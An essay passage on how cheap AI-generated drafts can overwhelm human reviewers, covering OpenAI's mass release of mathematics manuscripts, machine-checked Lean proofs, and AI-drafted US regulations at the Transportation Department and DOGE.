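Newcomers probably lose the most when maintainers reject work without reading it, because they have no record to be judged by. Suppose ten people used to send their first change each month, six of the changes were useful, and each of the ten took half an hour to review. The maintainer spent 50 minutes per useful change. If 20 more people now arrive and only two of them send anything useful, that time rises to almost two hours. The maintainer may reasonably stop reading strangers' work, but this also shuts out the six original newcomers whose changes were useful.

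Lamb used to put new contributors first because the project needed programmers and would benefit later from having taught them. He now plans to concentrate on people who use the software. Whether someone uses the software is a better test than whether their code looks AI-written, since a stranger can pass it by explaining a real problem. But students who want to learn by contributing will find it harder to get in, and the project may later have fewer experienced reviewers.

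### Why Congress can't simply refuse more

A cautious reviewer can reject many good papers or code changes without doing much harm. An editor who rejects a paper has others to print, and the author can try another journal. A legislature has less freedom to reject budgets. On the last night before a spending deadline, for example, Congress has no other budgets to choose from.

Caps on submissions would also be a poor fit for Congress. They make authors choose what to submit and stop a few authors from taking up everyone's time. If Congress limited the number of bills, leaders would have even more reason to put everything into one omnibus. A limit on length would address that directly, but leaders could usually get it waived, as they can with the 72-hour rule, while a programmer can't waive a maintainer's limit.

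Congress can copy these defences more easily when funding is not about to run out. Rejecting the 2026 permitting bill would have left the old law in place, much as closing Reymont's request left the old compiler in place. Members could have required an agreed outline and a hearing before anyone wrote hundreds of pages, and refused to consider a bill that skipped those steps.

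## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and machine-checked proof

OCaml's maintainers closed a 13,000-line pull request partly because nobody was willing to read it. On a single day in October 2026, mathematicians received far more AI-written work, but some of it came with proofs that a computer could check.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. An unreleased AI model had written the manuscripts. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A specialist who needed a working week to check each manuscript would take more than 14 years to check them all.

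The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It broke an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

Only three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn, but hardly anyone could have read most of them by then. Mistakes can also spread quickly when papers that depend on one another appear together. For example, one 62-page manuscript shows that no algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that it relies on two other new results from the same release.

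### Reading lists, objections and OpenAI's answer

Mathematicians began by sorting the manuscripts by subject. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a reading list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, covers 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and related fields. It groups the papers by problem so that specialists can find the problems they know, and it marks the groups that have computer-checkable code.

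Many readers struggled with the papers. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator on Mastodon who said that most or all of them were hard to read, even for experts. One reader had used Anthropic's Claude to produce a clearer version of one paper, and the commentator asked why OpenAI hadn't done the same. A clearer draft would have taken OpenAI little effort and saved time for everyone who read the paper.

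The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect their field from AI, objected to the whole project. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). OpenAI had said it drew on recommendations from an independent advisory group of mathematicians. The association replied that the group had first advised AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models at all. It also called posting over 700 documents at once a display of power rather than of scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

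金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says a spokesperson answered that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny, tried to correct errors promptly and withdrew papers it couldn't repair. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. On the day of the release, OpenAI had also promised to improve citations and explanations in future and to fund workshops on the major results.

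These promises may make later papers easier to read, but they don't limit how many arrive at once. Correcting errors after publication also depends on somebody finding them. Mathematicians can ignore the manuscripts, but someone who has spent three years on one of the 372 problems needs to know whether OpenAI has solved it. Holding back every paper without a computer-checked proof would have kept out the three OpenAI withdrew, but also hundreds of others, many of them probably correct.

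### How a proof checker works

A certificate is evidence that lets people verify a claim without repeating or reading all the work behind it. For example, 19 × 53 is a certificate that 1,007 isn't prime. Finding the factors takes some searching, but anyone can then check them with one multiplication.

Lean, a programming language from 2013, lets people write certificates for whole theorems. The author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Lean breaks the proof, however long, into small steps that must each follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. For example, one step might conclude that a fact holds for the number 7 because earlier steps proved it for every number. A small program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

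In *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same checks regardless of who wrote a proof or how, so a reviewer has to trust the kernel but not the AI system that wrote the proof. Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's has had at least one that put its reliability in doubt. Running several checkers written by different programmers reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them.

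The largest test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are spaced, in 17 million lines of Lean. At 300 lines an hour, the rate used earlier for the OCaml code, one person would need about 57,000 hours, or 28 working years, to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

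By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that, assuming standard set theory, they can't accept a false proof.

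Checking on this scale needs powerful computers. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, a mathematician describes how he soon ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Still, a reviewer can borrow a computer for a day, while nobody could supply mathematicians with 28 years of a specialist's attention.

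### What a person still has to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in the code. A person still has to check that this is the right theorem, which includes checking every definition and assumption behind it.

Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In a separate file, they define a prime as a whole number divisible by 1 and itself, but forget to rule out other divisors. Every positive whole number, including 1, now counts as prime. Since any even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1), the theorem has a one-line proof, and Lean accepts it. The proof is correct and the theorem looks right, but it isn't about real primes. A reader would notice only by opening the file with the definition.

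Xena gives an example where the mistake is in the statement of the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's usual symbol for whole numbers includes zero, so a careless author can write a version that is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version but accept a disproof, and someone could then announce that a computer had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

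Assumptions can also be faulty. Any statement about every number that is both even and odd is true, because no such number exists. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If the axiom is the theorem itself, the proof takes one line. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and Sutherland found only the three standard ones in the Riemann proof.

Finally, the formal theorem may be correct but weaker than the one in the paper. Around 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. But anyone who saw that a paper came with Lean code and read no further could have trusted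 a theorem that the code didn't check.

The amount left to read varies widely. One of OpenAI's papers rules out a quarter of the region where the Riemann hypothesis might have failed. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines, according to Leech and colleagues. The statement is short because its main definition comes from Mathlib, a library of Lean code that experts have already checked.

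When Mathlib lacks the definitions a statement needs, someone has to write them. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra, and the company Axiom has formalised its proof. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement, which would take about 19 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. The blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 unusual entries on the list. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines.

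He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its code proves it. If one of the definitions were wrong, a real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But this only catches mistakes that make a theorem false, and the Goldbach mistake made the theorem easier to prove.

### Letting the reviewer write the claim

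The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because Alpöge used the formal statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, rather than writing his own. Lean's users put that statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved, so nobody had to rely on his description of what he had done.

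With a certificate like this, a reviewer's effort depends on the length of the claim rather than of the proof, so padding gains the proposer nothing. The reviewer reads the same statement whether the proof has a thousand lines or 17 million. A reviewer who can only veto can still decide beforehand what the proposer must prove, much as the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can demand evidence before she approves.

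A proposer could still overload the reviewer with definitions, because the reviewer has to read those. The reviewer's best defence is to insist on definitions from a library it already trusts, though someone has to build that library carefully. After OpenAI's release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) supported a large effort to put mathematics into Lean in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but warned against doing it as fast as possible because they think a poor job would probably do lasting damage. For instance, a slightly wrong definition could end up in thousands of later proofs.

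A certificate also doesn't show why a theorem is true or whether it matters. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof but looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Editors who want to publish such a proof still need someone to judge whether readers can learn from it.

### What a computer can check in a law

Some of the work of reading a bill is mechanical. A program can check that every cross-reference points to an existing provision, that the words a bill strikes out appear in the old statute, and that the sums in a spending table add up to the stated total. It can also print the statute as it would read if the bill passed, like the marked-up version that Volokh wanted to give legislators. It could do all this for a 5,000-page bill nearly as easily as for a short one.

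Checking whether clauses contradict each other is harder, because someone first has to translate them into exact rules. Suppose one clause exempts households that earn less than $30,000 from a tax, and another taxes all income above $20,000 at 10%. A household that earns $25,000 owes nothing under the first clause and $500 under the second. A program would report a conflict, although a lawyer would probably read the first clause as an exception to the second. The translator has to decide which reading to use, and a legislator who relies on the program also relies on that decision.

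Exact rules also let legislators test a law on examples before they vote. The 2017 tax law accidentally made restaurants and shops spread their renovation costs over 39 years. The law didn't contradict itself, so a search for contradictions would have missed the error. But anyone who entered a restaurant's $100,000 renovation would have seen that it could deduct about $2,600 in the first year instead of $100,000.

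To get the full benefit of a certificate, legislators would write a short list of guarantees and require the drafters to prove that the bill satisfied them. One guarantee might be that existing privacy protections apply whenever anyone outside the IRS sees a person's tax return. Section 222 of the 2004 omnibus would have failed that test, regardless of the bill's length. Legislators would then need to study the guarantees closely, rather than all 3,646 pages of the bill.

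The proof would have to cover existing statutes as well as the new bill, so a legislature would need something like Mathlib for its whole body of law, and experts to check the translation. Legislators would also have to think of each danger in advance. In 2004, few would have thought to protect tax returns in a spending bill. A drafter who knew which dangers they had listed could write a harmful clause that avoided all of them.

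Even a perfect translation of a statute couldn't settle how a court will interpret it, and its meaning can change years after the vote. The 2026 permitting law lets agencies alter some permits only when the harm is "immediate". A translator would have to choose whether a slow rise in cancer rates counts, and a judge could later decide differently. This problem doesn't arise when a proof is checked, because the definitions in Mathlib stay the same while the checker runs.

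No proof can show that a law is wise. Legislators have to weigh cheaper electricity against damaged land, for example, and they may disagree about values as well as facts. A program can confirm that a budget adds up even if its forecast of tax revenue is far too high. It could also find no mistakes in the arithmetic of the Department of Transportation's analysis of drivers' hours, but the result would still depend on the assumption that drivers sleep through their compulsory breaks.

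## AI-drafted regulations and the human veto

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its employees how Google's AI system Gemini could write federal regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, among other things. An employee told the news organisation ProPublica that the presenter had said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule, with staff doing the rest. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026.

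The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency publishes to invite comments on a rule. One employee recalled that the actual legal text seemed to be missing. The presenter wasn't very worried about invented facts, since staff would be there to catch them. An employee also remembered him describing most of what goes into a preamble as "word salad".

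At a meeting the following month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, although complex rules can take months or years to write. According to meeting notes that ProPublica saw, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." The second phrase often means putting out so much material that opponents can't respond to it all, though Zerzan may only have meant that the department would issue many rules quickly.

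The department didn't answer ProPublica's questions. An employee briefed on one aviation rule said the department had already used AI to draft it, though the rule was still unpublished at the time. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rule-writing across the government, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one of them thought it was mostly marketing.

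### What the department has published

The U.S. Department of Transportation had announced part of the idea before the demonstration. *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, from the department's AI strategy for 2026 and 2027, promises "AI-assisted rulemaking" that will give companies a faster route to market. It also describes software that searches for outdated rules and a tool that sorts and condenses public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the department was using AI agents to categorise comments and detect whether they were favourable.

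In an AI policy dated 26 August 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results used for a final action document. This presumably includes final rules, although the policy doesn't mention rulemaking. The policy sets no minimum reading time and doesn't limit how many drafts one employee may validate. Offices can request a waiver for a compelling business reason. The published copy has a placeholder instead of an effective date.

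The department does not say in either document how many rules Gemini has drafted, so it is hard to tell how much of Zerzan's plan it has carried out.

### Who checks a draft

Department staff review what Gemini writes. The department then becomes the proposer and sends the draft to the White House, publishes it for comment, and may later have to defend it in court.

Staff who know the subject can spot an invented citation, a conflict with another rule, or a brake test that no train could pass. They have more trouble noticing what a finished draft leaves out, such as a kind of accident that Gemini omitted. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, points out that a lawyer can easily check an AI system's claim that a rule fits one court decision. Checking a claim that it fits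 every relevant decision could take as long as doing the research from scratch, and Ascher thinks agencies shouldn't use AI for tasks like that.

The Transportation Department also has fewer people to check the drafts. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, according to federal data cited by ProPublica.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a small part of the president's budget office, does the White House review. It normally has up to 90 days to review an important rule and can send it back. Its economists can find a weak estimate of costs and benefits, and it circulates drafts to other agencies, which can object if a draft conflicts with their own rules. It is less likely to find an engineering mistake. The office works for the president, who Zerzan said was "very excited" about the initiative, so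 it probably won't refuse drafts just because there are too many.

Public comment brings in people who know things the department doesn't. A railway can explain that a part is no longer made, and a union can explain how crews use it. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, published in February 2026, Ascher (2026) urged advocates to look for bad reasoning in the department's new proposals and press it to disclose when it had used AI. But commenters have no veto, and agencies sometimes skip the comment stage. In March 2026, the Office of Rep. Simon (2026) objected in a letter that the department was about to finalise changes to its civil rights regulations without taking comments. Outsiders therefore had no formal chance to correct the changes before they became final, whether or not AI had drafted them.

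Courts review a rule last, and only if someone with a stake in it sues. A judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, gave reasons that contradict its own evidence, or relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider. Ascher and Lewis argue in their blog post *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that AI drafts are prone to these faults, because an AI system can misread a long record or invent a fact. They also argue that officials who approve AI reasoning without doing their own have broken the law, even if the rule looks sound. No court had tested that argument when they wrote.

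Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect the law to make less difference. They think a judge is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI if the rule deals with the evidence and the main objections. But a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons might rule against it after learning that AI supplied them. On this view, courts will catch badly explained rules but may miss a bad rule that an AI system has explained fluently.

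Even a suspicious judge may find little to examine. Ascher and Lewis think an agency would have to explain how it chose, prompted and tested its AI system. But the Transportation Department's policy is to destroy prompts and outputs after seven days, unless staff have saved them elsewhere as official records. The government also buys most of its AI under rules for ordinary commercial goods, which give it little power to demand details of how a company trained a model, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*.

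### DOGE's plan to repeal half of all rules

Before the Transportation Department's effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, prepared a presentation in July 2025 on using AI to repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. DOGE counted about 200,000 rules and expected to remove 100,000 of them, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which drew on the Washington Post's account. A White House spokesperson said only that the administration was exploring "all options", according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

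The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal. Someone reading 240 words a minute would get through 2,880 words in that time, less than half of the typical preamble in Potter's data. The plan also allowed 0.01 seconds of review for each public comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), DOGE's tool made recommendations on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks, labelling each one "keep, delete, or partial delete". DOGE told staff that its proposed eliminations were "the default case" and that anyone who disagreed should give reasons in a spreadsheet, according to documents described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

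Here the proposer set the default decision, whereas in the earlier cases the reviewer or the law did. Employees had to write an explanation if they disagreed with a deletion but could leave the box empty if they agreed, so anyone who ran out of time had in effect agreed. If an employee had four hours to review 100 recommendations and each written objection took 20 minutes, they could object to at most 12, even if they spent no time reading the other 88.

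DOGE's slides left the final decision to agency staff. They repeatedly stressed that policy staff and attorneys should be closely involved, as Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* points out. The foundation is an advocacy group that favours deregulation, but its description of the slides fits the HUD documents, which promised staff control at every step. Staff had formal control, but it would have been easier to exercise if the spreadsheet had called for reasons to delete a rule as well as reasons to keep one.

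FedScoop's source couldn't tell from the documents whether HUD had repealed anything because of the tool. *FAR from the APA* cites a report that another agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, used the tool to write all of its deregulations. But according to Ascher and Lewis, the expected wave of repeals had not reached the White House for review by early 2026. They considered the plan's fate unknown, and Ascher was by then calling DOGE "erstwhile".

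### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write and amend the country's laws. The government planned to connect its laws to court rulings and data from public services, so that the system could track each law's effects and regularly suggest changes. It expected to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

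That figure was a forecast. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any law the system has drafted since, because the cabinet discusses bills in private. People still have to approve each law, but few of them are independent of the government. The cabinet prepares federal bills, an advisory council debates them, and the rulers of the seven emirates can enact a law even if the council objects. An American agency that issues a careless rule can expect a hostile company or campaign group to look for the mistake and sue. If the Emirates' cabinet stopped reading its AI system's suggestions closely, fewer people could stop a bad one than in the United States.

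### One day of drafting and 24 weeks of review

At 20 minutes per draft, an employee using Gemini could produce 24 draft rules in an eight-hour day. If reviewing one properly takes 40 hours, including looking up the statutes it cites and checking its facts, the day's drafts would need 960 hours of review, or 24 weeks of one person's time. The department would need 120 full-time reviewers to keep up with one employee drafting full-time, and 60 even if they worked twice as fast.

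The 40-hour review time is an assumption. A corrected address in a regulation might take an hour to review, and a new standard for aircraft engines might take months. A department also doesn't have to run Gemini all day. One with ten reviewers could request only ten drafts a week, which Gemini would produce in three hours and 20 minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to DOGE's plan on a larger scale. If each of 100,000 repeals needed its own proposal, spending 12 minutes on each would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work. Spending 40 hours on each would take 2,000 years. DOGE could meet its deadline only by assuming that almost nobody would need to read anything closely.

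### The case that a veto becomes a formality

Taken together, four claims suggest that human approval of AI-drafted rules and laws could lose most of its value:

- AI makes drafting almost free.
- People have a fixed amount of attention for reviewing drafts.
- Refusing a draft costs the reviewer something.
- Summaries of the draft come from the proposer's side.

If all of these are true, drafts arrive faster than people can read them, and reviewers can't practically refuse everything they haven't read. They approve most drafts based on summaries that the proposer supplied. They still have the legal right to refuse any draft, but they would have approved most of the same drafts even if the contents had been worse.

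Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper from August, turns the first half of this into a formula. Careful review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of texts in a period, *L* is the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. Drawing on an earlier argument, Naito holds that review becomes nominal once the load persistently exceeds capacity, provided that people remain accountable for errors and outsiders can keep submitting more.

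Suppose ten reviewers have 400 hours a week between them and receive ten drafts each week that need 40 hours each. If one draft in five contains a serious error and careful review catches 90% of these errors, about one error gets through every five weeks. If 30 drafts arrive each week instead, the reviewers have only a third of the time they need, so they catch perhaps 30% of the errors, and about four get through every week. Tripling the number of drafts therefore increases the number of missed errors 21-fold.

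Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis. The best evidence for it is Frakes and Wasserman's work on patent examiners, but they studied cuts in examiners' hours, not a surge in applications.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the much broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and staff offices. As AI takes over more of these roles, people could lose their influence even if the law still gives them the final decision.

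When a department needed its own attorneys to write a rule, it had to persuade them to do it. An attorney who thought the rule was unlawful could argue, ask for more evidence or work slowly, which amounted to a small informal veto. Leaders who can get a draft from Gemini in 20 minutes don't need that attorney's cooperation until the draft is finished, and by then another 23 drafts may be waiting.

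But Zerzan and his colleagues are the ones who gain from this at the Transportation Department, and Gemini didn't choose to overwhelm anyone. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025), who have written several essays on AI and lawmaking, suggest that power will instead shift from the executive to Congress, because legislators who can draft detailed laws with AI will leave fewer details for agencies to settle. They may be right about Congress as a whole, but an ordinary member would still have to vote on those longer, more detailed laws while knowing much less about their contents than the leaders who control the drafting.

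AI drafting doesn't always overload reviewers. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and a councillor revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues hadn't known this when they voted, but the ordinance was short enough to read easily, so they could have vetoed it if they had disliked the text.

### Drafting may not have been the slow part

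Agencies generally have to write a new rule to repeal an old one, and the process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025). Besides drafting the rule, they have to collect evidence, estimate costs, consult other agencies, wait for comments and answer them. Gemini can write that a new brake costs $400, but somebody has to check that figure. The EPA's air pollution proposals took about four years on average.

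Suppose a rule takes 52 weeks, ten of them for drafting. If AI reduced the drafting time to zero, the rule would still take 42 weeks, and the same people could finish about 24% more rules in a year. Reviewers would notice an increase of that size, but it wouldn't overwhelm them. If drafting took 26 of the 52 weeks instead, eliminating it could double output.

The expected wave of repeals from DOGE never came, which fits the idea that something other than writing them was holding agencies back. This is weak evidence, though, because DOGE was falling apart at the time and agencies may have feared lawsuits.

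AI could also shorten the other steps. DOGE estimated that people took about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments and that its tool would take only 2.4 hours. But 36 hours allows only about 1.3 seconds per comment, and a former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the work often took weeks. If the tool works well, it could therefore save more time than DOGE claimed.

Zerzan's target of 30 days makes sense only if the department shortens nearly everything that comes before White House review. But an analyst who spends a month estimating a rule's costs may discover that the rule is a bad idea, and the department loses that warning if it replaces the month's work with a paragraph from Gemini. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a law professor who used to work in the White House review office, making a similar point about writing: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

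### Who controls how much there is to read

Human attention is limited, but an agency chooses how many drafts to produce. Ascher argues that an agency should generate no more AI output than its staff can check. Naito accepts that the argument about nominal review applies only to institutions where anyone can submit, such as patent offices and journals. An institution that controls its own caseload may be able to keep up.

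The Transportation Department's leaders could therefore solve the problem for their own staff by asking for fewer drafts, but they wanted more. Staff can't cap the number of drafts their superiors request, and the department's policy doesn't set a cap either.

Reviewers at later stages have even less control. Suppose a safety group has two analysts and the department gives the public 60 days to comment. The analysts have about 690 working hours between them. If the department publishes four proposals in that time, they can spend about 170 hours on each proposal. If it publishes 24, they have about 29 hours per proposal, and they will probably choose a few and ignore the rest. The group can ask for more time, but the department decides whether to grant it.

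Naito's own remedy is to cap reviewers' weekly hours and let the remaining work wait. Submitters who send more or longer texts than their allowance would face an extra wait for each one. Journals have adopted similar quotas, but they count only papers, whereas Naito would also count length and other measurable features. A long queue is unpleasant, but everyone can see it, whereas no one can tell by looking at signed rules whether the signer read them.

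Hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems if their workload keeps growing by a steady percentage. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would delay the overload by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the workload by 95% would delay it by 11.4 years. But a transport department has a limited number of things to regulate, so its output probably won't grow by 30% every year. If its output rises once and then levels off, hiring can fix the problem.

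AI could also help reviewers read faster and so handle more texts. That restores the balance only if the help is reliable and reading speeds up as much as drafting did.

### What it costs to refuse

Refusing a regulation usually does much less damage than refusing a spending bill on the last night before funding runs out, because the existing rules stay in force. If the White House office that reviews regulations returns a draft repealing a braking standard for trains, the standard still applies. A reviewer who has no time to read such a draft can therefore refuse it or leave it in the queue with little harm to the public.

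Refusing a draft does more harm when the existing rules are dangerous. If a gap in the rules has caused a crash, that gap stays open while reviewers spend months checking a new rule. Even a mediocre draft might then be better than none, which is the best defence of Zerzan's "good enough".

An employee who keeps sending back drafts that the general counsel wants may lose a promotion or a job. A rule that a "qualified and responsible" person must validate the result wouldn't remove that risk. It could make things worse for that person, who would take the blame for a mistake in a text that nobody had given them time to check.

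Judges are better protected, but they have to justify striking down a rule. They sometimes leave a faulty rule in force while the agency fixes it, because removing it would be too disruptive. If many more rules led to lawsuits, judges might also become more lenient, as appeal judges did with civil cases during the surge in immigration appeals.

A proposer that admits lowering its standards gives reviewers a reason to reject its proposals. Judges normally assume that officials did their jobs properly, but lawyers challenging a Transportation Department rule can now quote the department's general counsel saying that a rule needn't be very good. Lauren McFerran, who runs the AFL-CIO labour federation's technology institute, told a panel in July that relying too heavily on AI could bring closer judicial scrutiny rather than more repeals, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role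 in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

### Who explains the rule to the reviewer

Agencies write the preambles to their own rules, so they have always been able to emphasise a rule's good parts. But a human author can at least be asked what the reasons for a rule were. Jones and Ünel warn that when an AI system justifies a safety standard, staff may be unable to confirm that the justification reflects how the system arrived at the standard. A preamble written afterwards to support a rule can be persuasive without revealing why the agency chose that rule.

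The presenter who called this material "word salad" disagreed with other parts of the government. The Administrative Conference of the United States (2026), which advises agencies on procedure, drew up a recommendation on preambles because courts have changed how they review rules.

AI may also summarise public comments for the officials who make the final decision. If the department's AI tool sorts the comments, those officials may see only its categories. A federal appeals court has said that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may break the duty to consider comments, and Ascher and Lewis think relying on a skewed AI summary might too. Officials could also skew the results deliberately. In 2025 DOGE staff had ChatGPT decide, in under 120 characters each, whether humanities grants counted as diversity programmes. At the July panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on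 Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could just as easily tell an AI system to ignore every comment that mentions race.

Agencies used contractors to sort comments long before this. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese told the same panel that they used to photocopy comments, cut them up and put the pieces into categories, and that software now does this quickly and rather well. An AI summary may be no more biased than a contractor's. Ascher suggests that an agency could test this by running the tool on the comments for an old rule and comparing the results with its own earlier analysis.

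Reviewers outside the department can use summaries by industry lawyers, unions and campaign groups instead of relying on the department's. But a rule that slightly raises the accident risk for millions of passengers may have no well-funded opponent, and then the department's summary could be the only one available.

### Which reviewers can protect themselves

| Reviewer | Limit how many drafts arrive? | Refuse without reading? | Demand shorter texts? |
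|---|---|---|---|
| Department leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Department staff | Only if leaders agree | Only at some risk to their careers | Only if leaders agree |
| White House office | Partly, by holding drafts or sending them back | Not openly, because it has to explain why it returns a draft | Yes, if the president supports it |
| Public commenters | No | They have no veto | They can only ask |
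| Courts | No | No, they have to hear a valid challenge | Only from the lawyers |
| Congress | Only by changing the law | Only by passing a law to cancel the rule | Only by changing the law |

The department's leaders could use every defence against overloading reviewers, but they are the least willing to do so. The White House office is the next best placed. It could announce a monthly limit on the drafts it will take from each department, or send back any draft that arrives without evidence that a specialist checked it. A president who wanted many repeals quickly would probably overrule the office.

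The president is unlikely to let Congress cancel a rule that his administration wrote. The Emirates' advisory council is even weaker, since the rulers can go ahead without it.

Courts can't limit what reaches them, but they can discourage carelessness by striking down rules. Suppose AI drafting saves a department ten weeks on a rule but raises the chance of losing in court from 10% to 40%. If a loss means starting again and taking another 52 weeks, the extra risk adds an average of 15.6 weeks, more than the drafting saved. A department that wanted its rules to last would therefore slow down.

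This deterrent is weaker when leaders mainly want a rule to take effect soon. Unless a judge suspends it, a repeal stays in effect during a lawsuit, so a railway that has stopped doing a safety inspection doesn't have to resume until someone sues and the department loses.

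## Whether AI-assisted reading helps the reviewer

AI systems can both write and read drafts. A legislator with a 1,500-page bill and one day to study it could ask an AI system where the bill mentions tax returns, what the bill does, what is wrong with it, or whether to vote for it. The first answer is easy to check because the legislator can turn to the cited page. Checking a recommendation to vote for the bill could take as long as reading it.

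AI-assisted reading covers four tasks: finding a provision, summarising, criticising, and judging whether to approve. A system that does one well may do another badly. The best evidence is on criticism, and most of it concerns scientific papers, because some journals publish their referees' reports, which researchers can compare with AI reviews.

### Finding and summarising

Anyone who searched the 2004 omnibus for "tax returns" would have found section 222 in seconds, but few people would have thought to look for those words in a spending bill. AI can help a reader who knows what worries them but not how the drafters phrased it. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *NoLiMa* by hiding one sentence in a text and asking a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, if the sentence said that a character lived next to the Semper Opera House, the question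 might ask who had been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered over 99% of these questions correctly when the text was short, but only about 70% when it was roughly 24,000 words long. Most of the other models did much worse.

Newer models can handle far longer texts, so these figures are out of date. The legislator can read any clause the system finds, but if it finds nothing, the legislator still can't tell whether the bill is harmless or the search missed something.

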